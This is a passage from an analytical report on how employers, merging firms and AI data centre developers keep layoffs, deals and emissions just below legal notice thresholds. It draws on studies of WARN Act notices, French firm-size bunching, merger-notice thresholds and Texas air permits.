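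Employers also file notices for each site separately, so one large layoff can look like several small ones. Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* reports that New York received more than 750 notices from 162 employers in not quite a year, covering nearly 28,300 workers. That is fewer than 38 workers per notice but about 175 per employer. Some of these employers will have made several unconnected cuts during the year, so neither average is the size of a typical layoff. Glassdoor argues that the problem isn't critical, because cuts spread thinly over many sites are still a move towards smaller, less visible layoffs. That is fair for its own question about worker anxiety, but the problem matters a great deal for identifying avoidance, because a firm that cuts 30 jobs in Ohio and 30 in Texas has not split a layoff under a law that counts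 each site separately.

The share of small notices could also have risen because there were fewer large ones. Of every 100 notices in 2015, 38 were small and 62 were large. If the number of small notices had stayed the same while large ones fell by about 40 per cent, the small share would still have reached 51 per cent.

The federal threshold was 50 in both 2015 and 2025, so it can't explain the growth on its own. Something else must have made notice more burdensome or small rounds easier. Publicity may be one factor. Glassdoor suggests that companies use rolling layoffs to reduce staff without making headlines, which would give them a reason to keep rounds small even without the WARN Act. Glassdoor's midyear update, *Worklife Trends 2026* (2026), put the share at 50 per cent for the year to mid-May, slightly below 2023–2025. A better test of the threshold's effect would be whether layoffs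 cluster at 45 to 49 people in states that use the federal number but not in New York.

### Who counts as having lost a job, and where

Employers can also keep the date and size of a cut but classify some of the departures differently. The regulations don't count resignations, so a firm that needs to cut 60 people from a large site can first offer money to volunteers. If 12 accept, the firm dismisses 48. Workers could still argue that leaving under threat of dismissal was not voluntary, but each would have to prove it.

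Transfers give firms more room to avoid notice. When a firm closes a plant because it is relocating or consolidating its business, an employee doesn't count as losing a job if the firm offers a post at another site within reasonable commuting distance, with a break of no more than six months, even if the employee declines. A firm closing a 60-person depot could offer 15 of them jobs at a warehouse half an hour away, leaving 45 job losses, too few to require notice. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the new job must not be so bad that offering it amounts to dismissal. For a post beyond commuting distance, the exemption applies only if the employee accepts within 30 days of the offer or the closing, whichever is later.

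Other labels are less effective for avoiding notice. An employer that announces a layoff of under six months and then extends it past six months owes notice for the whole layoff, unless the extension resulted from circumstances it could not reasonably have foreseen. Staff labelled temporary still count towards the threshold. If a firm closes a project with 40 temporary and 10 permanent workers, that counts as a plant closing affecting 50 workers, although only the 10 permanent workers are entitled to notice. Dividing a firm into subsidiaries with fewer than 100 employees each doesn't always avoid the rules either. Whether a subsidiary is a separate employer depends on how independent it really is, based on factors such as shared owners and directors, common personnel policies and who actually controls it.

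Agency staff and contractors work for someone else, so a company that relies heavily on them can cut a large part of its workforce with few job losses among its own employees.

Remote work is a harder case because the Act counts jobs at a single site. The regulations assign people who travel or work away from the firm's premises to the site that is their home base, from which their work is assigned, or to which they report. This rule is usually clear for the examples given, which are railway workers, bus drivers and salespeople. It is less clear for a programmer who works from home for a manager who also works from home.

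Suppose a firm has 100 people at its head office and 120 who work from home, and dismisses 60 of the home workers. If all the home workers belong to the head office site, the firm has cut 27 per cent of the site's 220 employees and owes no notice. If they form a site of their own, the firm has cut 50 per cent and must give notice. If each home is a separate site, no cut to remote staff could reach the threshold. The regulations forbid employers to use the catch-all definition for unusual organisations with the intent to evade the Act, but a firm that adopted remote work for ordinary reasons benefits from the ambiguity without any such intent.

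Under the regulations, an employer counts its workforce on the date the first notice is due. If the number that day is clearly unrepresentative, for instance because staff numbers have just dropped sharply, the employer can use an average or the number on another date instead. This makes it harder for a firm with 104 employees to dismiss five of them, wait a few weeks, and close as a firm of 99.

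### New York's question about automation

New York also asks employers to classify the cause of a layoff. Governor Hochul announced the plan in January 2025, and since March 2025 the state's notice form has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the job losses. An employer that ticks it has to name the technology.

No employer is known to have ticked the box for AI or automation on New York's WARN form. *New York WARN Act* (National Law Review, 2026), a law firm's article from May, counted more than 160 companies that had filed notices since the change and found none that blamed AI or automation. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), a Newsweek article from December, also reported none, but for "the year since" the change, so its count may stop in the spring.

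None of the roughly 160 employers ticked the box. If 2 per cent had been willing to, the chance of seeing no ticks would have been about $0.98^{162}$, or 4 per cent. The share willing to tick it could be 1 per cent, but it is unlikely to be 5 per cent.

The simplest explanation is that automation was not causing mass layoffs in New York. In an August survey by the New York Fed, the regional branch of the US central bank, more firms in New York and northern New Jersey were using AI than a year before, but very few reported layoffs because of it. They were more likely to retrain staff, and some were hiring less. A firm that responds to AI by not replacing people who leave never files a notice. Firms probably answered the survey more candidly than the government form, since a survey carries fewer consequences, and both sets of answers suggest that AI caused few layoffs.

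Employers give a different account in public. Giella cites the firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas, which found that employers had blamed AI for 142,393 US job cuts in 2026 by the end of November, or 21 per cent of all cuts, up from 54,694 at the same point in 2025. These figures count jobs rather than employers, cover the whole country and mostly postdate the New York count, so the two don't flatly contradict each other, but the gap is large. Investors tend to like AI, so a company may gain by telling them that cuts are part of an AI strategy, but it gains nothing by telling the state labour department the same. This difference makes the official count too low and could make the public one too high.

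The form may be part of the problem. According to the National Law Review article, the state never amended the statute, which leaves employers unsure whether they must answer, what "automation" covers, and whether AI has to be the only cause. An employer can also answer no in good faith if it cuts staff to move money into AI products, as some companies do according to Glassdoor's 2026 update. AI is the reason for such a layoff, although it hasn't taken over anyone's work.

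Bloomberg Government's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) named employers' reluctance as an obstacle when Hochul announced the plan. Without access to firms' internal records, nobody can tell how often firms stay silent out of reluctance rather than because they have nothing to report.

California's SB 951, signed on 30 September 2026 and in force from July 2027, similarly requires employers to disclose when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff. *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026), by the employment law firm Littler, notes that the thresholds, 60-day notice period and penalties stay the same. A bill in New York would go further and make the cause part of the trigger for notice. Employers with 50 or more full-time staff in the state would have to give notice when AI or other automation, "in whole or in substantial part", eliminated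 jobs or cut hours by a quarter of total workforce time within twelve months, with penalties of up to $10,000 a day for wilful breaches. Currently, an employer that admits to automation only has to add one line to a form it must file anyway. Under the bill, the same admission would bring a new notice duty and a 90-day transition period for the workers, giving employers a much stronger reason to find another explanation.

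### Britain: one establishment, and one open breach

Britain sets a lower threshold than the United States and counts job losses over a longer basic period. Under the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, an employer that proposes to make 20 or more people redundant at one establishment within 90 days must consult their representatives and notify the government. It must do so at least 30 days before the first dismissal, or 45 days if it proposes 100 or more redundancies. Failing to notify the government is a criminal offence in Britain, whereas no American agency can sue an employer for failing to give notice.

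The word "establishment" causes the same trouble as "single site". When the shop chains Woolworths and Ethel Austin collapsed, workers in bigger branches received compensation for the lack of consultation, but thousands in branches with fewer than 20 staff did not. Neither chain had split its branches to avoid the rule. Their union, USDAW, persuaded an appeal tribunal in 2013 to ignore the words "at one establishment", so that employers would have to add up redundancies across all their branches. In 2015 the European Court of Justice ruled that an establishment is the unit to which a worker is assigned, which restored the branch-by-branch count.

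P&O Ferries ignored the rules rather than looking for a way around them. On 17 March 2022 it dismissed 786 seafarers without warning and replaced them with cheaper agency crews. A week later its chief executive, Peter Hebblethwaite, told members of Parliament that the company had known it was required to consult the unions but had chosen not to, because no union would have accepted the plan. The company offered the seafarers compensation instead, and almost all of them took it. In August 2022 the Insolvency Service, which investigates such offences, decided against a criminal prosecution because it saw no realistic prospect of conviction.

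P&O announced this breach itself, so detection was certain, and it still found it cheaper to pay than to comply. At the time, tribunals could award each worker at most 90 days' pay for a failure to consult. The Employment Rights Act 2025 doubled that maximum to 180 days from April 2026. It also adds a second trigger for consultation, planned for 2027, that will count redundancies across all of an employer's establishments against a separate threshold set in regulations.

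## Clustering below a threshold: firm size and merger notices

*Morton* and the lawyers' accounts do not show how many firms stay under a threshold on purpose. Those firms file nothing, so researchers study the sizes of the events instead. If firms shrink, split or reprice their activities to stay below a threshold, there will be unusually many events just under it and unusually few just over it. Economists call this pattern "bunching" and have measured it for French firms at 50 employees and for American mergers at the value above which the parties must notify the government.

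### How economists measure bunching

Economists first developed the method to study taxes, and Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, reviews how it spread to social insurance, education and regulation. A guide on the World Bank's Development Impact blog sets out the steps. The researcher counts the events of each size and chooses a window around the threshold where avoidance may have distorted the counts. The researcher then fits a smooth curve, usually a polynomial, to the counts outside the window and extends it across the window. The extended curve is an estimate of how many events of each size would have occurred without the rule.

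Let $n_j$ be the observed count in size class $j$ and $\hat n_j$ the count the curve predicts. If the classes $L$ to $T$ run from the bottom of the window to the last class below the threshold, the excess as a share of the expected count is

$$b = \frac{\sum_{j=L}^{T}(n_j-\hat n_j)}{\sum_{j=L}^{T}\hat n_j}.$$

The invented forestry rule requires notice for fellings of 100 trees or more. Suppose satellite images let the office count every felling in a year, including those it was not notified of.

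| Trees felled | Fellings counted | Fellings expected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–84 | 44 | 44 | 0 |
| 85–89 | 41 | 41 | 0 |
| 90–94 | 52 | 38 | +14 |
| 95–99 | 63 | 35 | +28 |
| 100–104 | 12 | 32 | −20 |
| 105–109 | 17 | 29 | −12 |
| 110–114 | 26 | 26 | 0 |
| 115–119 | 23 | 23 | 0 |

The office chooses a window of 90 to 109 trees and draws a straight line through the other four counts, which fall by three per class. Below the threshold it finds 42 more fellings than the 73 it expected, so $b$ is 42/73, or 58 per cent. Above the threshold, 32 of the expected 61 are missing. If the whole excess came from firms trimming fellings of just over 100 trees, it would equal the shortfall. Splitting could account for the ten extra fellings. A firm that divides 190 trees into two fellings of 95 adds two events just below the threshold and removes one from far above it, outside the window.

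The percentage depends on the window, so percentages from studies with different windows aren't comparable. With a window of 95 to 104 and a line through the other six rows, the office would find only 27 extra fellings, but these would be 76 per cent of the expected count.

The method assumes that the counts would be smooth without the rule, which may not hold. If many small woods happen to have about 95 trees, the bulge there has nothing to do with avoiding notice. Foresters who estimate their fellings will also report exactly 100 far more often than 99 or 101. Because the duty to give notice starts at 100, these reports fall on the notice side and hide some of the bunching. If the duty started at 101, they would look like avoidance. Researchers check for these problems by looking for a similar bulge where no threshold applies, or by seeing whether the bulge moves when the threshold does.

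Marx (2018), in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, identifies two less obvious sources of bias. First, some people respond to a threshold by giving up the activity altogether. If the notice duty leads some firms to abandon large fellings, the counts above the threshold drop and pull the fitted curve down, so a normal number of fellings below the threshold looks excessive. Second, the standard method ignores that a firm's size this year depends on its size last year. In Marx's simulations with household income data, standard methods found bunching too often, and they overstated it among charities. Following the same people or firms over several years avoids both biases.

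### French firms with 49 employees

In France a firm takes on several duties and costs when it reaches 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) lists a works council (an elected staff body with its own budget), a health and safety committee, a profit-sharing scheme, higher costs for collective dismissals, and monthly reports to the labour ministry on every employment contract. A firm that stays at 49 employees avoids all of these, though only the monthly reports resemble a notice duty.

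Garicano and colleagues used the tax returns of all French firms, about 2.2 million a year, from 1995 to 2007, and based their main estimates on manufacturers in 2000. The number of firms normally declines smoothly with size, but these data show unusually many firms with about 46 to 49 employees, a sharp drop at 50, and unusually few firms from there up to about 59. About 12 per cent of firms with 49 employees stayed the same size the next year, compared with 4 per cent of those with 47 and 2 per cent of those with 52.

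To estimate the cost of the duties, Garicano and colleagues used the whole distribution of firm sizes, not only the bulge. In most countries the number of firms of size $n$ is roughly proportional to $n^{-\beta}$, which gives a straight line on logarithmic axes. In the French data $\beta$ is about 1.8, and the line for firms above the gap is parallel to the line for small firms but lower, as if every larger firm had shrunk by the same proportion. A fixed cost of crossing the threshold would produce a bulge and a gap but not this drop, so Garicano and colleagues attribute the drop to a cost that rises with each worker, equivalent to a 2.3 per cent tax on labour.

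Their model also gives a fixed saving worth 94 per cent of one worker's annual pay, perhaps because the information firms must collect helps them run the business. The net cost to a firm with 50 employees is then $50 \times 0.023 - 0.941 = 0.209$ of one worker's annual pay, or about €6,700. If this is right, a modest cost was enough to visibly distort the distribution of firm sizes.

The estimates for the whole economy are much less certain. Garicano and colleagues put the loss at 3.4 per cent of GDP and 140,000 jobs if French wages adjust only partly to the extra cost, and at 1.3 per cent of GDP if they adjust fully. Nearly all of the 1.3 per cent is the time and money firms spend on the duties, which the estimate treats as waste. Only 0.02 per cent of GDP is lost output. In a 2013 version of the paper, they put the loss below 1 per cent with flexible wages and above 5 per cent with rigid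 ones. Their 2.3 per cent estimate ranges from 0.7 to 5.9 per cent, depending on how quickly they assume returns diminish as a firm grows.

Gourio and Roys (2012), in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, model the same peak differently. In their model, a firm pays a one-off cost the first time it reaches 50 employees and a payroll tax in each later period. Garicano and colleagues doubt that a one-off cost explains much of the peak, because firms that had already been above 50 within the past five years also clustered at 49.

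### Smaller firms, or smaller numbers on the form?

A firm that reports 49 employees on its tax return may have stopped hiring at 49, or it may actually have 53. Garicano and colleagues thought misreporting could not be a major factor, because contracts and pension rights make workers hard to hide and France had about one labour inspector for every 100 firms with ten or more employees. They also found that annual hours per worker rose from about 1,650 to 1,710 just below the threshold, as one would expect if firms were having existing staff work longer instead of hiring.

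Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, checked the tax returns against social security records, in which employers report each employee individually because the reports determine pensions and other benefits. When the researchers rebuilt each firm's headcount from these records for 2002 to 2015, using the same definition as the tax form, the peak at 49 disappeared.

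The mismatches between the two sources follow a pattern that is hard to explain as error. Tax returns often understated employment even at sizes where firms had nothing to gain, but the share that did so rose from about 50 per cent to about 70 per cent near the threshold. Firms with 50 or more employees were unusually likely to leave out just enough employees to report 49, even when they were more than 20 employees over the threshold. If the social security records were simply noisy, a matching group of firms with 48 employees should also have reported 49, but Askenazy and colleagues found no such group.

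Under-reporting was safe because the headcount on the tax form usually doesn't affect a firm's tax, so the tax authorities had no reason to check it. Labour inspectors were looking for workers whom the employer hadn't declared at all. Under the labour code, the works council and profit-sharing duties depend on a different number, the full-time equivalent workforce, in which a half-time employee counts as half. Employees and unions generally couldn't calculate that number because they had no access to the contracts. But they could look up the headcount in the firm's public accounts, and it seems to have become the trigger in practice. The share of firms with a works council jumps from about 25 to 60 per cent where the declared headcount reaches 50, but doesn't jump where the reconstructed full-time equivalent does. In one dispute over profit-sharing for 2005, which France's highest civil court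 settled in 2017, the workers' side counted 50.31 employees in one month and the employer's auditor counted 49.98.

A firm that reports 49 employees when it has 53 is relabelling. The law counts the real workforce, so a firm that uses the lower number to escape the duties breaches them. Bunching alone doesn't show whether firms are breaching the duties or lawfully avoiding them.

The two teams still disagree about some of the evidence. Garicano and colleagues also saw a jump in social security headcounts, though a less clear one, while Askenazy and colleagues saw none. The extra hours might come from the misreporting itself. If a firm with 51 workers declares 49 and a researcher divides its total hours by 49, hours per worker look 4 per cent too high, which is close to the observed rise of 3.6 per cent. Whether this explains the rise depends on how Garicano and colleagues calculated hours.

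Most of the peak probably comes from firms under-reporting their headcount. The real workforce of firms that declared 49 employees grew about as fast as that of firms just over the line, and ten years after first under-reporting, firms were almost as likely to be above 50 employees as firms that hadn't under-reported. Askenazy and colleagues conclude that the cost estimates, which assume that firms complied, may be too high. They found small signs of a real response, since the reconstructed headcounts of firms near the threshold changed slightly less from year to year. Some public subsidies also end at about 50 employees, so part of the real response may come from firms trying to keep them.

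French firms could also have split themselves into smaller companies. Garicano and colleagues found the same break at 50 employees among independent firms as among members of larger groups, so splitting can't be the main cause. The break is weaker when they count employees across all of a group's subsidiaries, which could mean some groups divided their staff this way.

### Mergers that no longer needed notice after 2001

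Merger law is a closer parallel than layoff law to notice before an AI model's release, because the parties have to tell the government and then wait. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976, firms that plan a large enough merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, and normally wait up to 30 days before completing it. The Act doesn't determine which mergers are legal, so the agencies can also challenge a merger that needed no notice, but they first have to find out about it.

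In 2001 the minimum deal value requiring notice rose from about $15 million to $50 million. Since 2005 it has followed the growth of national income, and it is now about $134 million. In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) used the 2001 increase as a natural experiment, since mergers between the old and new thresholds no longer needed notice while larger ones still did. Wollmann also separated mergers between competitors, which are the most likely to harm customers, from other mergers. If government scrutiny had been deterring mergers, their number should have risen after 2001 mainly among competitors whose deals no longer needed notice.

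Notices fell by 70 per cent, investigations of the newly exempt mergers fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors in that group rose sharply. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, 2023) cites Wollmann's estimate of up to 324 additional mergers between competitors a year over the following decade, involving firms with combined annual revenue of $53 billion.

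Few of these firms had to restructure anything. They made deals they would probably not have tried if they had expected the government to look at them. A notice duty can therefore have a large effect even if officials rarely act on the notices.

Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objects that Wollmann showed an increase in mergers but no harm to competition. This was a fair criticism of the 2019 paper, but Wollmann's later study of kidney dialysis partly answers it. The government sets most dialysis prices, so clinics compete mainly on quality. Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* summarises his findings that exemption from notice cut the likelihood of enforcement by about 90 per cent, and that exempt acquisitions that concentrated ownership made care worse.

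*Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* (Aggarwal and Baxamusa, 2025) compares unreported takeovers of listed companies across the economy with reported mergers. The unreported takeovers were followed by less research spending, fewer patents and more concentrated industries. This comparison is weaker evidence of cause, because small takeovers may differ from large ones in ways unrelated to notice.

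### Deals priced just under the line

Kepler and colleagues tested whether firms also adjust the deals themselves. They collected 19,886 US mergers and acquisitions announced between 2001 and early 2020, leaving out finance, utilities and hotels. Because the threshold changes every year, they measured each deal by its distance in dollars from that year's threshold and grouped the deals into ranges $2.5 million wide.

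| Deal value | Deals counted | Deals expected | Difference as a share of expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $2.5 million below the threshold | 176 | 121 | +45% |
| Up to $2.5 million above the threshold | 96 | 141 | −32% |

The 45 per cent is probably too high. The test they used normally takes the average of the two neighbouring bars as the expected count, so the depleted bar just above the threshold lowers the expected count just below it, and the swollen bar just below raises the expected count just above. This would explain why the expected count in the table is larger above the threshold, although smaller deals are usually more common. Working backwards from the table, the bars on either side of this pair must be about 146 and 106. A straight line between those two gives an excess of about 33 per cent below the threshold and a shortfall of about 20 per cent above it. The 33 per cent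 is within the range of 28 to 45 per cent that Kepler and colleagues report for their estimates as a whole.

They also used a test by the economist Justin McCrary, which smooths the counts on each side of the threshold separately and compares the two curves where they meet it. By that test, deals just above the threshold were about half as common as deals just below it. The cluster didn't appear at values further from the threshold, at the following year's threshold, or among hotel and property deals, which never need notice. The threshold was exactly $50 million until 2005, and buyers and sellers like round prices, but that preference should have produced a cluster in hotel and property deals too.

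A buyer can lower the official value of a deal without paying much less for the company. One way is an earnout, an extra payment that the seller receives later if the business meets agreed targets. Suppose a company is worth $140 million and notice is required from $134 million. The buyer offers $120 million now and up to $25 million later, and the parties estimate the later payment at $10 million, which makes the official value $130 million. Among deals within 10 per cent of the threshold, 16 per cent of those below it had earnouts, compared with 11 per cent of those above. The target's chief executive had a continuing financial tie to the buyer in 80 per cent of deals below the threshold, compared with 68 per cent of those above, which may help explain why some sellers accepted a lower price.

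The FTC found the same weakness when it ordered five large technology companies to disclose a decade of acquisitions. According to Wollmann's *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* (2023), the agency uncovered more than 1,000 unreported mergers, many of which would have required notice if the threshold had counted debt, deferred pay and later payments to sellers. Leaving these out of the threshold gives firms a reason to shift more of the price into them.

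Evidence that these deals harmed customers is weaker. Profit margins across the industry rose by 1.1 percentage points more after mergers of competitors just below the threshold than after those just above it. In a comparison of only three deals, Kepler and colleagues found that shop prices rose after one just below the threshold but not after the other two.

Their sample also excludes mergers without a published price, which Wollmann found made up almost 60 per cent of US mergers between 1994 and 2011. Firms that had lowered a price to avoid attention would have good reason not to publish it. After 2001, mergers without a published price increased by nearly 50 per cent relative to those with one. Wollmann worked out some of the missing prices from annual accounts, in which listed companies must state their total cash spending on acquisitions. If a company spent $40 million in a year and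 bought one firm, the price was $40 million. Most of these prices were between $10 million and $100 million, so the Act would have required notice of most of these deals before 2001. A study limited to published prices may therefore miss much of the bunching.

In dialysis, however, Wollmann found no bunching, and attributed this to the legal risk of deliberately avoiding a filing. Many harmful mergers in the industry fell below the threshold, but firms apparently did not need to adjust deal prices to keep them there.

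Across the whole economy, repricing also appears to have mattered far less than where Congress put the threshold. Kepler and colleagues found 55 extra deals over 19 years, or about three a year, while Wollmann estimated up to 324 additional mergers a year below the raised threshold. Their count covers only deals with published prices in a narrow band, so the true gap is smaller, but the count would have to be about a hundred times too low to close the gap.

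### The rule against deals arranged to avoid notice

The HSR rules already forbid arranging a deal to escape notice. Under Rule 801.90, the government must disregard any transaction or device that the parties used "for the purpose of avoiding" the duty to notify, and apply the Act to the substance of the deal. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations, one company is buying a chain of stores from another. Instead of filing, the two sign five contracts for $12 million each, covering four stores apiece, to be completed on five successive days. Each contract is too small to require notice, but the rule treats the five as one $60 million purchase.

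Under the 90-day rule for layoffs, an employer that waits until day 91 is safe whatever its motive. Rule 801.90 instead has no time limit and depends entirely on the firm's purpose. Firms therefore have no fixed cutoff to plan around, but officials have to prove why a firm acted as it did.

After a case about Toshiba's sale of its medical equipment subsidiary to Canon, FTC staff explained how they judge purpose. The companies had arranged shares and options so that Toshiba gave up its whole interest before anyone filed. According to FTC staff, this defeated the point of advance notice, because the agency would have had no effective way to stop the purchase if it had found the purchase unlawful on review. The companies settled for $5 million.

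FTC staff treat a deal structure as an avoidance device if the benefit that motivated it comes from avoiding or delaying the filing, but not if the benefit is unrelated, such as a tax saving. They rejected some lawyers' argument that a structure is safe if the deal as a whole has a legitimate business purpose. The law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The FTC Explains How It Determines Whether a Transaction Is Structured* quotes the passage at length.

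The FTC has also withdrawn its staff's 2003 guidance that paying a special dividend before a sale could never be an avoidance device. Under that guidance, a company worth $150 million, including $30 million in cash, could pay the cash to its shareholders and then sell itself for $120 million, below the threshold. A company now has to consider why it is paying the dividend.

The rule is harder to apply when the parties change the kind of deal and not its price. The HSR Act covers purchases of shares and assets. Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, instead took a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, another designer of AI chips, and agreed to hire its key employees, apparently without either company filing a notice. In a letter of 19 March 2026, Senators Warren and Blumenthal suggested that this might be a transaction for avoidance, according to HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids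 HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026). Under the staff's test, the answer depends on why Nvidia preferred a licence to a purchase. It had a reason unrelated to notice if it wanted only the technology and the employees, but not if it wanted the whole business and chose the licence to escape review.

Proving that a firm meant to avoid notice is hardest for the deals in Kepler and colleagues' cluster. Their counts imply that, of the 176 deals just below the threshold, firms moved perhaps a quarter to a third there, but it's impossible to tell from the counts which ones. Any buyer can say that ordinary bargaining set the price, and most would be telling the truth. This probably explains how bunching can persist despite a rule against it. A call-in power avoids the problem of proof by letting agencies demand notice of a deal below the threshold, whatever the firm's motive.

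### No estimate for the WARN thresholds

No published study appears to have measured bunching at the WARN Act's thresholds. According to the Cleveland Fed study, Addison and Blackburn listed firms structuring layoffs to avoid coverage as one possible reason for the Act's small early effect, but had no strong evidence for any particular reason.

The main obstacle is data, because the method needs counts on both sides of the line. The old official series on mass layoffs started at 50 workers, so it would miss a cluster at 45 to 49. Infoplease's *Distribution of Extended Mass Layoff Events and Separations by Size of Layoff* reproduces the figures for 1999, when 2,175 of the 5,675 events involved 50 to 99 workers. A shortage of layoffs at 50 to 55 could in principle show up, but not in a class that is 50 workers wide. Employers' notices also mostly leave out layoffs below the line.

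Records of every job at every site, such as those behind payroll taxes, would fill the gap. A researcher could handle the one-third rule as Kepler and colleagues handled a moving threshold, by measuring each layoff's distance from the number that would have required notice at that site. A layoff of 64 at a site with 200 full-time workers would be two below the line, as would a layoff of 295 at a site with 900. The French case is a reason to use records that employers have to get right for some other purpose, rather than headcounts they supply for the rule itself.

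## How AI data centres have stayed below public-notice thresholds for air permits

AI data centres, the buildings full of chips that train and run AI models, need so much electricity that many developers now put gas turbines and diesel generators next to them. New transmission lines in Texas take five to seven years, according to *The Great Power Secession* by the law professor Hester (2026), so a developer that relies on the grid can wait years for power. On-site power needs an air permit, and the type of permit determines whether the neighbours hear about the project before it goes ahead. Air permits are therefore direct evidence of how companies that build AI infrastructure behave around a notice threshold.

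### Major permits, minor permits and caps

Under the US Clean Air Act, a firm generally needs a permit before it builds a significant source of air pollution. State agencies issue most of these permits under programmes that the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approves. A plant needs a major permit if it could emit a certain tonnage of a pollutant in a year, usually 100 tons for 28 listed types of plant and 250 tons for all others. The threshold can be lower where the air already breaches federal standards. An applicant for a major permit has to study the effect on local air, install strong pollution controls and go through a public comment period. Plants below the threshold need only a minor permit.

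States differ in how much they tell the public about minor permits. Texas has two kinds that involve no notice of the individual project.

| Texas permit | Typical use | Public notice of the individual project |
|---|---|---|
| Permit by rule | Small, common sources such as dry cleaners, and now emergency diesel generators | None |
| Standard permit | Smaller power plants, often within weeks | None, though the public could comment when the state wrote the standard terms |
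| Major permit | Plants above the threshold | Notice, comment period and possible hearing |

This makes sense for dry cleaners, because the regulator has already set the conditions and would learn little from a hearing on each shop. The lack of a hearing matters more for power plants. Hester notes that Texas has no law on where power plants may go and no state environmental review act, so the air permit is in practice the main state approval they need. The major route isn't always slow. Texas reportedly approved one 519-megawatt gas plant three weeks after the application. Firms that stay below the threshold may therefore want to avoid pollution controls and public objections as much as delay.

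Officials compare the threshold with a plant's "potential to emit", the most it could emit at full capacity, not its actual emissions. A firm can lower that figure by accepting a binding limit on the plant's running hours or fuel. *Guidance on Limiting Potential to Emit in New Source Permitting*, by EPA officials Hunt and Seitz (1989), sets out which permit conditions have this effect.

Suppose a data centre has 50 diesel generators that together emit one ton of nitrogen oxides, a cause of smog, for each hour they all run. If they ran all year, they would emit 8,760 tons. Because they are only for emergencies, the firm can use the EPA's default assumption of 500 hours a year. That gives 500 tons, still five times a 100-ton threshold for a major permit. If the firm accepts a limit of 99 hours a year, its potential to emit falls to 99 tons and it needs only a minor permit.

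The EPA is open about this option. Its web page for developers, *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*, links to the 1989 memorandum and to a 1995 framework under which polluters "may legally avoid" certain other requirements of the Act. The public benefits because the firm has to keep its generators off for most of the year. But the neighbours may lose their chance to comment, and they depend on the regulator to check the hours.

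### Thirty-eight data centres in Texas

*This permit, common for dry cleaners*, a 2026 investigation by the news organisation Floodlight, identified at least 38 Texas data centres that had obtained minor air permits for on-site power since 2024. The permits cover more than 2,100 backup diesel generators and together allow nearly 2,500 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. More than half of the data centres had given the state emissions estimates just below the level that would have required public input and a fuller review. Near San Antonio, a data centre owned by the developer Vantage received permission to emit 99.8 tons a year, where the threshold was 100.

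This looks like the bunching that economists find in merger prices, but Floodlight did not estimate how many data centres would have been just below the threshold without the rule, and it gave no cutoff for "just shy". Its sample also contains only data centres with minor permits, so it can't be used to check for a gap above the threshold. Even so, the pattern is hard to attribute to chance. If "just shy" means within a tenth of the threshold, and the 38 estimates were spread evenly below it, about four would be that close, but Floodlight found at least 20.

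Caps on running hours are the most likely explanation for emissions totals just below the threshold. A firm that accepts a cap has an incentive to ask for the highest one that keeps its permit minor. Someone almost certainly chose the figure of 99.8 tons, whereas a merger price may result from bargaining. The choice was lawful if the limit is genuine. The permits can't show how many of these firms would have needed a major permit without a cap, or how many would have bought fewer generators.

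### Abilene: ten turbines, then 41 more

The developer Crusoe began building OpenAI's flagship Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, in the summer of 2024. That year the developers obtained minor permits for ten gas turbines and 62 backup diesel generators. The permits allow the site to emit more than 1.6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year and a combined 1,000 tons of other harmful pollutants. The combined total can be this high because the threshold applies to each pollutant separately. Omaira Garcia, who lives about 500 yards from the power plant, told Floodlight that she heard of the project only after construction had started.

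The following year the developers applied for their first major permit, for 41 more turbines and 18 more generators. This application involves public comment, environmental review and the best available pollution controls. But by then the first buildings and turbines were in place, and it was too late for residents to object to having any gas plant there.

Two EPA doctrines address this sequence. One treats a minor permit as a "sham" if a firm obtains it as a first step towards the major plant it intends to run. The other, aggregation, uses the same idea as the 90-day rule for layoffs. Under the policy that the EPA reconsidered in 2018, officials combine substantially related changes and presume that changes three or more years apart are not substantially related.

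Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the EPA, told Floodlight the staggered permits could violate the aggregation policy and that everything should have gone into one permit. Two former employees of the state regulator, the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), agreed that Stargate should have needed major permits from the start. One of them, James Doty, doubted that the company had suddenly decided to expand. In May 2025 the developers were advertising contracts for 1.2 gigawatts by the end of the year, more than three times the 360 megawatts of the first gas plant.

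The timing fits Buckheit's view, since the second application came well within three years and was for the same campus. The advertisement is weaker evidence, because it dates from after the first permits and a developer can contract for 1.2 gigawatts from the grid without planning to generate it. OpenAI and its partners also didn't announce Stargate until January 2025, so demand for the site may really have grown. Whether the first permits were a sham depends on what the developers planned in 2024, and the evidence for that would be in their internal documents rather than the permits.

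Crusoe told Floodlight that it would use the turbines only for backup, that the project had contributed to the local economy, and that it took neighbours' concerns seriously. The permits allow continuous use, however, and none of the replies Floodlight printed addresses the split between permits. TCEQ did not answer specific questions but said that it only issues permits that comply with state and federal rules, including those on public participation. Kathryn Guerra, the other former employee, said that the agency had a backlog of more than 1,400 enforcement cases and had resolved 39 in the past year. The agency replied that it had carried out more than 100,000 investigations in 2025 and that its few enforcement actions reflected high compliance. Enforcement actions would probably also be rare if most of the restructuring is lawful.

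### One site, two owners

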